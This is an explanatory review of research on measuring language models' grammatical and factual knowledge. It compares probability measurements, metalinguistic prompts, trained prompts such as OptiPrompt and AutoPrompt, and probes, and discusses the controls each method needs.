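To probe a model for grammar, researchers need labelled sentences and access to hidden states, and they have to justify their interpretation of what the probe itself learned. They can avoid this by using the model's output, either comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two sentences or asking it in plain English which sentence is better. Both methods count as prompting, but they often give different results, and some prominent claims that models lack grammatical knowledge relied only on asking the model.

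### One pair of sentences, measured twice

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

The direct method multiplies the probabilities of the successive words. Both sentences begin with "Every child", so that part cancels out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model then gives "has" a probability of 0.02 and "have" 0.0005, and gives "studied" 0.001 after "has" and 0.002 after "have". The grammatical ending has a probability of 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002, and the ungrammatical one 0.0005 × 0.002 = 0.000001. The grammatical sentence is 20 times as probable, so the model passes.

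The other method uses what Hu and Levy call a *metalinguistic* prompt, which is a question about language. The researcher asks the model whether a single sentence is good English, requests Yes or No, and compares the probabilities of those two words. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.9 for the grammatical sentence and 0.7 for the ungrammatical one, with "No" getting the rest. "Yes" is the more probable answer for both sentences, so the model gets only one of the two right, which is no better than guessing. But "Yes" was less probable for the ungrammatical sentence, so the grammatical difference did affect the output, although a bias toward "Yes" kept it from changing the answer.

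In a second version of the question, the researcher numbers the two sentences, puts both in one prompt and compares the probabilities the model gives to "1" and "2". Hu and Levy ran each prompt with the sentences in both orders and averaged the results, so a bias toward the first option could not raise or lower the model's score.

To do well on either version, the model has to process the instruction, apply its grammar to a quoted sentence and express the result as the requested word. A failure at any of these steps produces a wrong answer. The direct method only requires the model to predict text, which is the first thing every language model learns to do.

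### Agreement falls as the question moves away from prediction

Hu and Levy used four tasks:

- **Predicting a word.** The model had to supply the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items. The news dated from March 2023, so it was very unlikely to be in the training data.
- **Comparing two words.** In 395 pairs, one ending was plausible and the other was not, as in "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview".
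- **Judging single sentences.** The model saw one sentence at a time from 735 grammatical minimal pairs, which came from BLiMP and a similar collection called SyntaxGym.
- **Comparing two sentences.** The model saw both members of the same 735 pairs at once.

They wrote three metalinguistic prompts for each task and tested six models. Three were versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

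Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best score. The few exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when the prompt included an instruction. On the grammar questions, every model that beat chance did better when given both sentences together than when given each one separately.

Hu and Levy also tested whether the two methods agreed on individual items. For each pair of sentences, they took the difference in log probability and the corresponding difference between the model's answers, then correlated the two across pairs. The correlation was high for some combinations of task and prompt, but it generally weakened as the task became less like predicting the next word and as the prompt put more text between the sentence and the model's answer.

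Hu and Levy suggest a way to apply the distinction between *competence* and *performance* to language models. In linguistics, competence is what a speaker knows, and performance is what the speaker does on a given occasion, when tiredness or a long sentence may interfere. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction does not apply to language models, because a model computes the same probabilities however much time it has. Hu and Levy accept that the computation is fixed, but they treat the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to questions about them as its performance. On this view, a wrong answer may mean only that the model could not use the relevant information when asked that question.

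Measuring probabilities works best for studying word prediction, because a model's probabilities are by definition what it predicts. They are a less direct measure of grammar, since a sentence can also be improbable because its words are rare or because it describes something odd. Minimal pairs remove most of these effects, but a model might still prefer "child has" to "child have" just because the first combination is more common. Test collections therefore include sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are", where the correct verb is "are" but "cabinet is" is the more common combination.

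The direct method also requires access to a model's token probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. OpenAI also removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for another model. For many commercial systems, outsiders may only be able to test a model by asking it questions in words.

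### Do models lack human-like grammar?

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models for judgements and reached a much more negative conclusion. The models performed near chance on some tasks, and their answers were unstable and leaned towards yes. Dentella and colleagues contrasted this with human performance and questioned whether such models could be the basis for a theory of human language.

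In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues re-evaluated the same materials by comparing the probability of each sentence with that of a minimally different partner. According to the survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models now scored at or near the ceiling on most of the phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, as in "The rat the cat chased died". Humans were close to chance on those items too. The differences in probability between partners also strongly predicted people's judgments of the sentences.

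In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this applies different standards to humans and models and so overestimates the models. The objection has merit, because people had to judge sentences, while the models only had to assign a higher probability to one sentence in a pair. Hu and Levy's own results suggest that the pair task is easier. A test of whether a model judges sentences as people do should give both the same task, and the models of 2023 did badly on that task.

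But the dispute began with a stronger conclusion, about the models' knowledge of language, and the probabilities are better evidence on that question than the answers. A model can't reliably give grammatical sentences higher probability, across many constructions and with distracting words in between, unless something in its computation distinguishes them from ungrammatical ones. Unlike probing, comparing probabilities involves no training on labels, so the distinction can't have come from the researcher's tool. The comparison still doesn't show how the model makes the distinction, or whether people make it the same way.

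### Right answers without special access

Linguists often ask speakers whether a sentence sounds right, assuming that speakers can consult their own grammar. A model might answer such a question correctly without using the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Its training data includes textbooks and online arguments about usage, so it could apply a rule from those instead.

Agreement between a model's answers and its probabilities also does not show that the model has special access to its own grammar, because most competent models prefer the same sentences. A better test compares the model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of a second, very similar model. If the first model has special access, its answers should track its own probabilities more closely. Only cases where the two models' probabilities differ are informative.

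In 2025, Song, Hu and Mahowald tested a range of open models both by asking them about grammar and by comparing probabilities. The models did well on both, but the tests found no evidence that they had special access to their own internal states. The large failures of 2023 are therefore no longer typical, but a correct answer about grammar is still not a report on the model's internal state.

### When a probe succeeds and the answer fails

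He, Nie and colleagues (2024) added probes to the comparison in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*. They used minimal pairs in English, Chinese and German to test Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested both base versions, which have only been pre-trained, and chat versions, which have been trained further to follow instructions. On syntax, probes scored 97%, questions scored 56.1%, and direct probability comparisons fell in between. The researchers conclude that even sentence probabilities understate a model's competence and that probes could serve as the ground truth.

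That conclusion goes too far, because the probes were trained on labelled examples of the constructions, while the prompts contained no examples. The control does little to correct for this. He and colleagues replaced each sentence's hidden state with a random vector, trained a second probe on those vectors, and lowered the original probe's score if the second one scored above 50%. But a separately drawn random vector contains no information about its sentence, so the second probe should score about 50% on new sentences however easy the task is. Hidden states from a randomly initialised model would have been a much stricter control, since they preserve information about the words.

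Comparing base and chat models gives a more convincing result. Instruction training significantly improved answers to questions about grammatical form but barely changed the probe scores. The training seems to have taught the models more about how to handle the question than about grammar.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) found a similar gap for questions about cause and effect. They used 80 items that contradict common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. In instruction-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe trained only on items that fit common sense recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own Yes or No answers were right only 35 to 52.5% of the time.

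The table gives a selection of their models. "Yes" was the correct answer for 47.5% of the items.

| Model | Said "Yes" (%) | Answer correct (%) | Probe correct (%) | Probe on random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-trained | 100 | 47.5 | 100 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 61.3 | 51.2 | 99.4 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-trained | 70.0 | 50.0 | 99.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 28.7 | 51.2 | 100 | 68.3 |
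| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-trained | 80.0 | 52.5 | 100 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-trained | 18.8 | 48.7 | 100 | 69.2 |

As a control, Ding and Zhang gave each type of cause and effect a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These probes scored above 50%, probably because 13 of the 31 types occurred in both the training and the test items, so a probe could memorise their labels. The real probes scored about 30 points higher, so memorised types cannot explain their success. The gap is the same in the base models as in the others, so instruction training did not create it.

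Instruction training may still change the bias toward "Yes" or "No" that leads to wrong answers. The 14-billion-parameter base model answered "Yes" to 29% of the items and the instruction-trained version to 80%, though their accuracy was almost the same. The smallest model in the table answered "Yes" every time, so its 47.5% accuracy is the share of items for which "Yes" was correct.

A serious problem with the probe's score, though, is that the labels were partly confounded with the format of the question, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge. They rest their claim on a second set of items that separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. On these items, the probe and Qwen2.5-14B's ordinary Yes or No answers were both always correct. The better-controlled items therefore support the claim that causal direction is decodable, but they show no gap between the probe and the model's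 answers.

Evidence that the models use what the probe reads is also mixed. On 30 pairs that fit common sense, removing a related direction from the hidden states eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for a question and its reversed version, while removing a random direction changed almost nothing. But moving the hidden state along the related direction shifted accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Copying in a whole hidden state from a matching commonsense item corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. This is weak evidence, because copying a state from so late in the network may just copy the other prompt's answer.

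Changing the question had a much larger effect. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26% when asked whether one thing caused the other, and 99% when asked to choose between an arrow from the first to the second and one pointing the other way. The second question is easier because it assumes that one of the arrows is correct. Still, anyone who had asked only the first question would have badly underestimated what the model could do with the story.

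### A preference for one label

True-or-false questions have the same weakness. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, gave 16 models statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false, and others concerned invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate, so no model could have learned whether they were true. When asked to classify the statements, models tended to overuse one label. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often.

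Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each class, stops such a model from scoring well just because the test contains many false statements. But it does not recover the information the habit hides, such as the drop in "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.7 in the invented example above.

In some of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's settings, common truth probes did worse than asking the model. Because these probes were trained only on true and false statements, they often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. They also transferred poorly to new topics. A new probe with separate outputs for true, false and neither did considerably better.

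All such comparisons are also hard to interpret because the labels reflect what people know, and a given city or drug may never have appeared in the model's training data. A wrong answer could mean either that the model failed to express a fact it had learned or that it never learned the fact.

### The case for prompting

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that researchers are too dismissive of prompting. They distinguish *prompt engineering*, which looks for whatever wording scores best, from *prompt science*, which varies prompts to test claims that could turn out false. They count reading output probabilities as prompting, so their defense of it also covers Hu and Levy's direct method.

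Holtzman and Tan's best argument is that a probe can detect only a property the researcher already has in mind, whereas people found many of the most important abilities of language models by trying things out. For instance, adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt raised scores on mathematics problems, and this led to training methods built around written reasoning. They argue that work on model internals has mostly confirmed hypotheses researchers already had. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split hidden states into separate concepts, are meant to find concepts that researchers didn't anticipate, but several studies have found them unreliable.

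Prompting also leaves the model unchanged and adds no adapter or trained probe that could be responsible for part of an ability. And it measures behaviour that people care about. If someone wants to use a model to correct essays, its answers about grammar matter more than a preference that appears only in its probabilities.

Careful prompting can reveal limits as well as abilities. Holtzman and Tan write that early work with GPT-4 suggested a range of striking new skills, but later prompting studies showed that some were fragile. For example, the model could decode a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet but had trouble encoding text with it. A person who understood the cipher could do both, so the failure is good evidence against the simplest explanation of the model's decoding, which is that it understood the cipher.

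All this strongly supports using prompting to find and test regularities in behaviour. Holtzman and Tan go further and call it the most impactful method for finding out what is inside large models. That claim is harder to accept, because the cipher result rules out one explanation of what the model does but leaves many internal mechanisms possible.

### Making a failed prompt informative

A successful prompt is weaker evidence about the model if the wording helped produce the answer, as in one of Ding and Zhang's tests. Adding worked examples with written reasoning raised the share of "Yes" answers to one form of their causal question from 11% to 79%, on items where "Yes" was usually hard to obtain. Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a general rule that the examples added to the prompt. To detect simpler shortcuts, researchers can swap the order of the options, rename the labels and use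 invented words that could not have been in the training data.

Failure is harder to interpret. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the mistake of ignoring factors that can make a model perform badly even though it has the relevant competence. The demands of the question are one such factor, and a researcher can test for them by using exactly the same format on items so easy that failure would be absurd. If a model accepts "Child every studied has" as good English, we learn almost nothing from its judgment of a subtle agreement error.

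If the model passes that check but keeps failing on the harder items, across several wordings and with the labels swapped, there is much stronger evidence of a real gap in its abilities. The evidence is stronger still if the model's probabilities also don't favour the grammatical sentences. Even then, measuring probabilities can be the method at fault. An appendix to *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* describes a small test of GPT-3.5 on minimal pairs in Mandarin. The model chose the right sentence about 80% of the time when asked, but gave it the higher probability only 60% of the time. This may be because OpenAI had optimised the model for English, and a lone Chinese sentence gave it too little context, while the questions included more Chinese text.

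## Testing for stored facts with written and trained prompts

A badly worded question can make a model appear to lack knowledge it has, so researchers have good reason to look for better wordings. They can write these by hand or have a computer search for them, using questions with known answers as training data. The prompts found by search score much higher, but tests of factual knowledge showed that some of the improvement comes from the training data rather than the model.

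### Filling in the blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced a test called LAMA in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). It breaks a fact into a subject (Dante), a relation (place of birth) and an object (Florence). For most relations, they wrote one template, such as "X was born in ___", and replaced X with each subject. They counted a model as knowing the fact if it ranked the right word above every other word in a list of about 21,000. Later studies mostly use the part of LAMA that covers 41 relations with 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database.

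BERT-large got 32.3% of these facts right without any further training. A baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0%. On capital cities, where a common answer hardly helps, BERT-large scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%.

Petroni and colleagues called such scores a lower bound on the facts a model has stored. The words "Dante was born in" do not contain "Florence", so if the model supplies it, the information must come from the weights. A failure may be due to the template. LAMA's citizenship template was "X is ___ citizen", which needs an adjective such as "Norwegian", but the right answers were country names such as "Norway". BERT-base scored 0.0% with that template and 41.5% with "X is a citizen of ___".

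Even for handwritten templates, this is a lower bound on the model's information about the answers, not quite on the facts it stores. Petroni and colleagues warn that BERT may have learned only which words tend to occur together. A model that guesses "Rome" for anyone with an Italian-sounding name will sometimes be right about people it has no information on.

### From choosing words to training vectors

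Jiang and colleagues (2020) developed a method called LPAQA. They collected alternative templates by mining text and paraphrasing, tried them on Wikidata facts that are not in LAMA, and kept the ones that worked best. This raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 34.1%.

AutoPrompt, by Shin and colleagues (2020), builds a prompt from scratch. It puts several empty slots, usually five, between the subject and the blank. An algorithm estimates which word in the vocabulary, placed in one of the slots, would most increase the probability of the right answers to the training facts. It puts that word in the slot and repeats the process many times. The score rose to 42.2%, though the prompts are gibberish. For example, the prompt for the position a person held is "X explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___".

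Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. BERT turns tokens into vectors anyway, so one can skip the tokens and train the vectors. Their method, OptiPrompt, starts from random vectors or from those of a handwritten template. It then adjusts them to minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ log P(object | subject, v₁, …, vₘ),

where the sum runs over the N training facts for one relation and v₁ to vₘ are the trained vectors. BERT's own weights stay fixed. In BERT-base each vector has 768 numbers, so a prompt of five vectors has 3,840 trained numbers. OptiPrompt scored 47.6% with five random starting vectors and 48.6% when it started from the handwritten templates.

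The 48.6% score may not mean that BERT contains at least that share of the facts, even though its weights haven't changed and the training facts don't overlap with the test facts. Training a prompt on the fact that Dante was born in Florence, for example, should give it no information about where John Donne was born.

### How to score well without knowing anything

In an invented test, a model must name the continent for each of ten places, seven in Antarctica, two in Europe and one in Asia. A model with random weights scores 70% if a trained prompt makes it answer "Antarctica" every time. Another model has learned where six of the places are, but the handwritten prompt "X is located in ___" leads it to answer with a country for three of them, and it scores 30%.

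Training pushes a prompt towards the constant answer. If the predictions with a prompt don't vary by place, the loss is lowest when Antarctica gets a probability of 0.7 every time, which makes it the most probable answer for every place. A prompt needs very few bits to supply that one word. Balanced accuracy would reveal this, since the constant answer scores 100% on Antarctica and 0% on the other two answers, or 33% overall.

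LAMA's continent relation is very similar, with 705 of its 975 places in Antarctica. BERT-base scored 25.4% with the handwritten prompt and 86.3% with OptiPrompt. When Zhong and colleagues trained an OptiPrompt on a randomly initialised BERT, it still scored 72.3%, and all its correct answers were "Antarctica". For the Welsh mountain Snowdon, the pretrained BERT predicted "Wales", which is true but not a continent, with the handwritten prompt, and "Antarctica" with either AutoPrompt or OptiPrompt.

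### Training the same prompts on a random network

Zhong and colleagues ran this control on all 41 relations. On a slightly reduced version of the test, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the pre-trained BERT-base and 19.9% with a randomly initialised copy. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 51.9% and 19.8%.

A simple classifier fitted to the training facts, without any language model, scored 17.3% on LAMA by always choosing the most common answer. A second classifier, which also used the words in the subject's name, scored 24.6% because it learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

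AutoPrompt scored 0.0% on the random network, but it still seems to have learned from the training facts. On the pre-trained BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time, and the prompt about positions quoted above produced "bishop" for every subject in the test. Zhong and colleagues suggest that searching for words is harder on a random network, so the control can miss what a prompt adds to a pre-trained one.

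Prompts in ordinary English can have the same effect. When LPAQA changed "X has the position of ___" to "X has the position of a ___", the share of "bishop" answers rose from 9.5% to 50.9%, compared with a true share of 27.3%.

We also can't subtract 19.9 from 50.8 and treat the difference as a measure of the facts stored in BERT, because BERT may well store some of the facts that the random network predicted correctly. Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the test facts into easy and hard. They called a fact easy if at least one of three models fitted to the training facts predicted it correctly: the classifier that used the words in names, a BERT fine-tuned from fully random weights, or a BERT fine-tuned after they had randomised only its word vectors. They called all other facts hard.

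| Accuracy of BERT-base (%) | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: 10,546 facts | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard: 23,493 facts | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All facts | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten templates by 26.7 points on easy facts and only 2.4 on hard ones. OptiPrompt beat them by 34.1 and 8.7 points. Trained prompts therefore gained most on facts that could be predicted from the training facts. Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better than AutoPrompt both at learning from the training facts and at retrieving facts stored in BERT. For example, OptiPrompt correctly answered that the Canadian politician William Lyon Mackenzie King worked in Ottawa, while the handwritten prompt produced "Canada" and LPAQA produced "London".

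The 8.7 points are only a rough estimate of what better prompts revealed, because some hard facts may be guessable from patterns that the three models missed but a prompt could use. Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still said it was unclear whether optimised prompts bring new knowledge into the model.

### Trained prompts as a replacement for probes

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used trained prompts to test for grammar and related properties. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by the word or phrase to label, and it had to output a symbol for the right label. Handwritten instructions worked poorly, so they trained a *prefix*, a sequence of up to 200 artificial tokens placed before the input, and kept GPT-2's weights fixed. They claim that this method learns much less of the task on its own than an ordinary probe.

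The table gives their results for parts of speech. The random tags come from Hewitt and Liang's control task, which assigns an arbitrary tag to each distinct word.

| Method | Real tags, pre-trained GPT-2 (%) | Real tags, random GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, pre-trained GPT-2 (%) | Random tags, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
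| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

The evidence for their claim comes from the random GPT-2, where the prefix hardly beat the 12.6% accuracy of always choosing the most common tag, while both probes did far better. The same happened with three of the other four properties they tested. On the last, whether two phrases refer to the same thing, no method beat always choosing the most common label.

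The results on random tags suggest the opposite. The prefix learned 74.5% of these tags, so its selectivity was 19.8 points, the lowest of the three methods. Li and colleagues respond that the control task is flawed. All three methods did worse on random tags when GPT-2's weights were random, so success on this task depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

That criticism of the control task is fair, but the claim is still unsupported. GPT-2 cannot have learned arbitrary tags in pre-training. The prefix must have learned them from the training examples, with the help of a network that already distinguishes words well, and it could have learned real tags in the same way. Its failure on a random GPT-2 shows that a prefix needs a working network to learn, and AutoPrompt's 0.0% shows much the same. Li and colleagues compare a prefix to an adapter and suggest that noise in a random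 network may stop the prefix from learning. They also concede that the prefix learned at least which label was most common.

### Instructions and worked examples

An instruction such as "answer with the name of a continent" clarifies what the question means. Worked examples do this too, but they also contain answers. If three examples in a row end in "Antarctica", the model may well give that answer more often, even without trained vectors. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) added example facts to LAMA's prompts, and *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports that this kind of prompt improved scores significantly. The improvement alone doesn't show whether the examples clarified the relation or hinted at the likely answers. Swapping the answers among the examples would help separate these two effects, because it keeps the format and the frequency of each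 answer but breaks the link between subjects and objects.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measured the effect of worked examples on a logic task. Qwen3-0.6B had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and half the conclusions did. Without examples, the model answered "Yes" every time, but it usually favored "Yes" over "No" more strongly when the conclusion was valid (AUROC 0.880).

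Four worked examples raised accuracy from 50% to 81.9%, but raised the AUROC only to 0.893. The model's overall preference for "Yes" fell from 4.64 standard deviations above the point of indifference to almost exactly that point. Subtracting a single fitted number from the preference raised accuracy to 81.0%. An equally good correction could be calculated knowing only that half the right answers were "Yes". The examples therefore taught the model little logic and mainly corrected how readily it said "Yes".

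*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the instruction "think step-by-step", which supplies no answers, improved GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of trivia questions. This model already reasons before it answers, so the instruction had less to add.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared answers with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning brought out simple facts that were otherwise practically unreachable. Part of the benefit came from the additional computation, regardless of what the text contained. The rest came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. When the model made up these facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. The model produced the related facts itself, so a correct answer is better evidence about what the weights store than one that follows worked examples, though the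 model may have inferred the answer rather than recalled it.

### Facts that a model holds but rarely states

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models contain facts that their outputs don't reveal. They collect many candidate answers to a question and score each one using information from the model. They then define knowledge of the fact, relative to that way of scoring, as

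K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

*External* scores use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their *internal* score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if the average K is higher with an internal score than with any external one, and the difference is statistically significant.

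One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is confusing because BMW makes an engine called the B58. For Gemma 2 9B, they show two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. When the answers were ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "BMW" came first, "Volvo" second and "Volvo Buses" last, so K was 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave a K of 5/8. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so K was 1.

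Gekhman and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe gave the highest K for every model and relation. K averaged 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, and the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative differences, so they don't mean that 40% of the facts were hidden.

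For 7.2% of the questions, the model wrote no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked every correct answer above every incorrect one. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

The probe was trained on other questions about the same four relations, so it could rely on regularities in them, as trained prompts do. In the Volvo example, a rule that ranks answers higher when they share a word with the question would also get a K of 1. Gekhman and colleagues chose relations with answers that are hard to guess and kept the test facts out of the training set. But OptiPrompt's training facts didn't overlap with LAMA either, so keeping test facts out isn't enough to rule this out. Training the same probe on a randomly initialised model would be a sensible check.

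### Is the knowledge really hidden?

Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. In their logic test on the smallest model, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.964, and the model's preference for "Yes" reached 0.887. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.989 and 0.980. They don't test factual recall, though. A general bias towards "Yes" also can't explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores leaves it unchanged.

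More worrying for probes, they also found that when models had to write the conclusion themselves, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. These models often failed by writing fragments, which is less likely with short factual answers. But *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt.

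A probe on a different model's hidden states is a good control for such shortcuts, since those states should also contain anything obvious from the text. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) made this comparison on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own states predicted its correctness better than probes on the other model's states in all nine configurations. On mathematical questions, they had no advantage. So a model's hidden states seem to contain some information about its factual recall that another model's states lack, although predicting whether an answer is correct is easier than identifying the correct answer.

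Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, suggest that the right prompt might bring out facts that seem accessible only through hidden states. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model can supply its missing part, in at least one of two formats, after reading the passage that precedes it in the article. They count it as *known* if the model can answer all four questions about it, two of which reverse the subject and object. For each format or question, more than half of the model's gradable answers must be right.

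GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25 to 33%. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models encoded but couldn't recall without it. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes studies of model knowledge for rarely checking what a model's training data contained. Calderon and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, but they chose Wikipedia because developers almost certainly include it.

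Some of the gap between encoding and knowing follows from their definitions. If a model passes each question with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it passes at least one of two 99% of the time but all four only 66% of the time. This 33-point gap appears even though the questions are equally difficult. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, which would shrink this effect. The definitions also don't easily explain the multiple-choice results. Models produced the right answer less often for reversed questions than for direct ones, but picked it from the options equally well.

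## Models trained on shuffled words that still do well after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model even more than a trained prompt can, so a high score afterwards may not reflect what the model learned in pre-training. But when BERT and similar models scored very well on tests of language understanding, one popular explanation was that they had learned English grammar in pre-training.

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested this explanation by pre-training models on sentences with scrambled words. English relies heavily on word order, which is all that distinguishes "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". The models' scores fell by only a few points, whereas scrambling should have ruined them if models need grammar for these tests and can learn it only in pre-training.

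### What the shuffling changed

The experiment used RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that learns by filling in blanked-out tokens. RoBERTa processes all the tokens in a text at once. Its only information about their order comes from *position vectors*, which are trained vectors that it adds to the tokens, one for each position. Sinha and colleagues pre-trained it from scratch on books and Wikipedia in several versions:

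- **Shuffled words.** Each sentence kept its words, but no word stayed in its original position. "The old man fed his dog" might become "fed dog the his old man".
- **Shuffled chunks.** Three further models had the same treatment, except that runs of two, three or four words stayed together.
- **Word frequencies only.** A program filled the whole corpus with words drawn at random according to how common they are, so words from the same sentence no longer appeared together.
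- **No positions.** The text was normal, but the model had no position vectors.

They then fine-tuned each model, as well as a RoBERTa with no pre-training, on several tasks using examples in normal word order. The table gives accuracy in percent. PAWS is a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning because some words have swapped places.

| Task | Ordinary text | Chunks of four | Shuffled words | Frequencies only | No positions | No pre-training |
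|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 92.5 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 66.9 | 77.6 | 62.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 71.9 | 63.4 | 65.7 |
| Is this film review positive? (SST-2) | 93.8 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 89.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 70.6 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| The same, with swapped words (PAWS) | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 58.6 | 57.2 | 56.6 |

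Across all the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling the words in the pre-training data lowered the score by 3.3 points on average, while skipping pre-training lowered it by about 21. Pre-training on shuffled sentences therefore provided roughly 84% of the benefit of pre-training on normal ones. The model trained on word frequencies alone scored 18 points lower than the one trained on normal sentences, so most of the benefit came from seeing which words occur in the same sentence.

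The only task directly about grammar was judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. It gave almost no usable result, because the ordinary model's score of 52 had a standard deviation of 21 between runs.

### Probes that missed the damage

Sinha and colleagues also trained probes to recover dependency trees from the hidden states. On one standard collection of parsed sentences, a linear probe found 66.5% of the links in the ordinary model, 66.5% in the model trained on chunks of four, and 57.2% in the model trained on shuffled words. On another collection, it scored 66.3% on the ordinary model and 65.7% on the one trained on word frequencies, although the latter's score varied by about 7 points between runs.

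That last model can hardly have learned English grammar from words drawn at random. The probe must have learned most of what it needed from its own labelled examples and from whatever the hidden states preserved about each word's identity and position. A control task with random labels is meant to detect this problem.

Tests that required no training gave a different result. Sinha and colleagues blanked out a verb and compared the probabilities each model gave to its singular and plural forms. On sentences from Wikipedia, the ordinary model preferred the right form 91.2% of the time and the model trained on shuffled words 59.0%, where chance is 50%. On a set of constructed minimal pairs, the scores were 88.1% and 70.7%. A third set showed almost no difference, but its results varied by more than 10 points between runs. So shuffling badly damaged the model's grammar, though the damage barely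 showed in fine-tuned scores or trained probes.

### What the conclusion assumes

Sinha and colleagues think models like RoBERTa succeed mostly because they learn statistics in pre-training about which words occur together, which give fine-tuning a good starting point. They conclude that the models' success is most likely not due to discovering syntax in pre-training. They also acknowledge that the tasks may be too easy to measure linguistic ability.

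A good score after fine-tuning shows that the task can be done without knowledge of word order only if shuffling removed the information about word order and fine-tuning didn't supply that knowledge.

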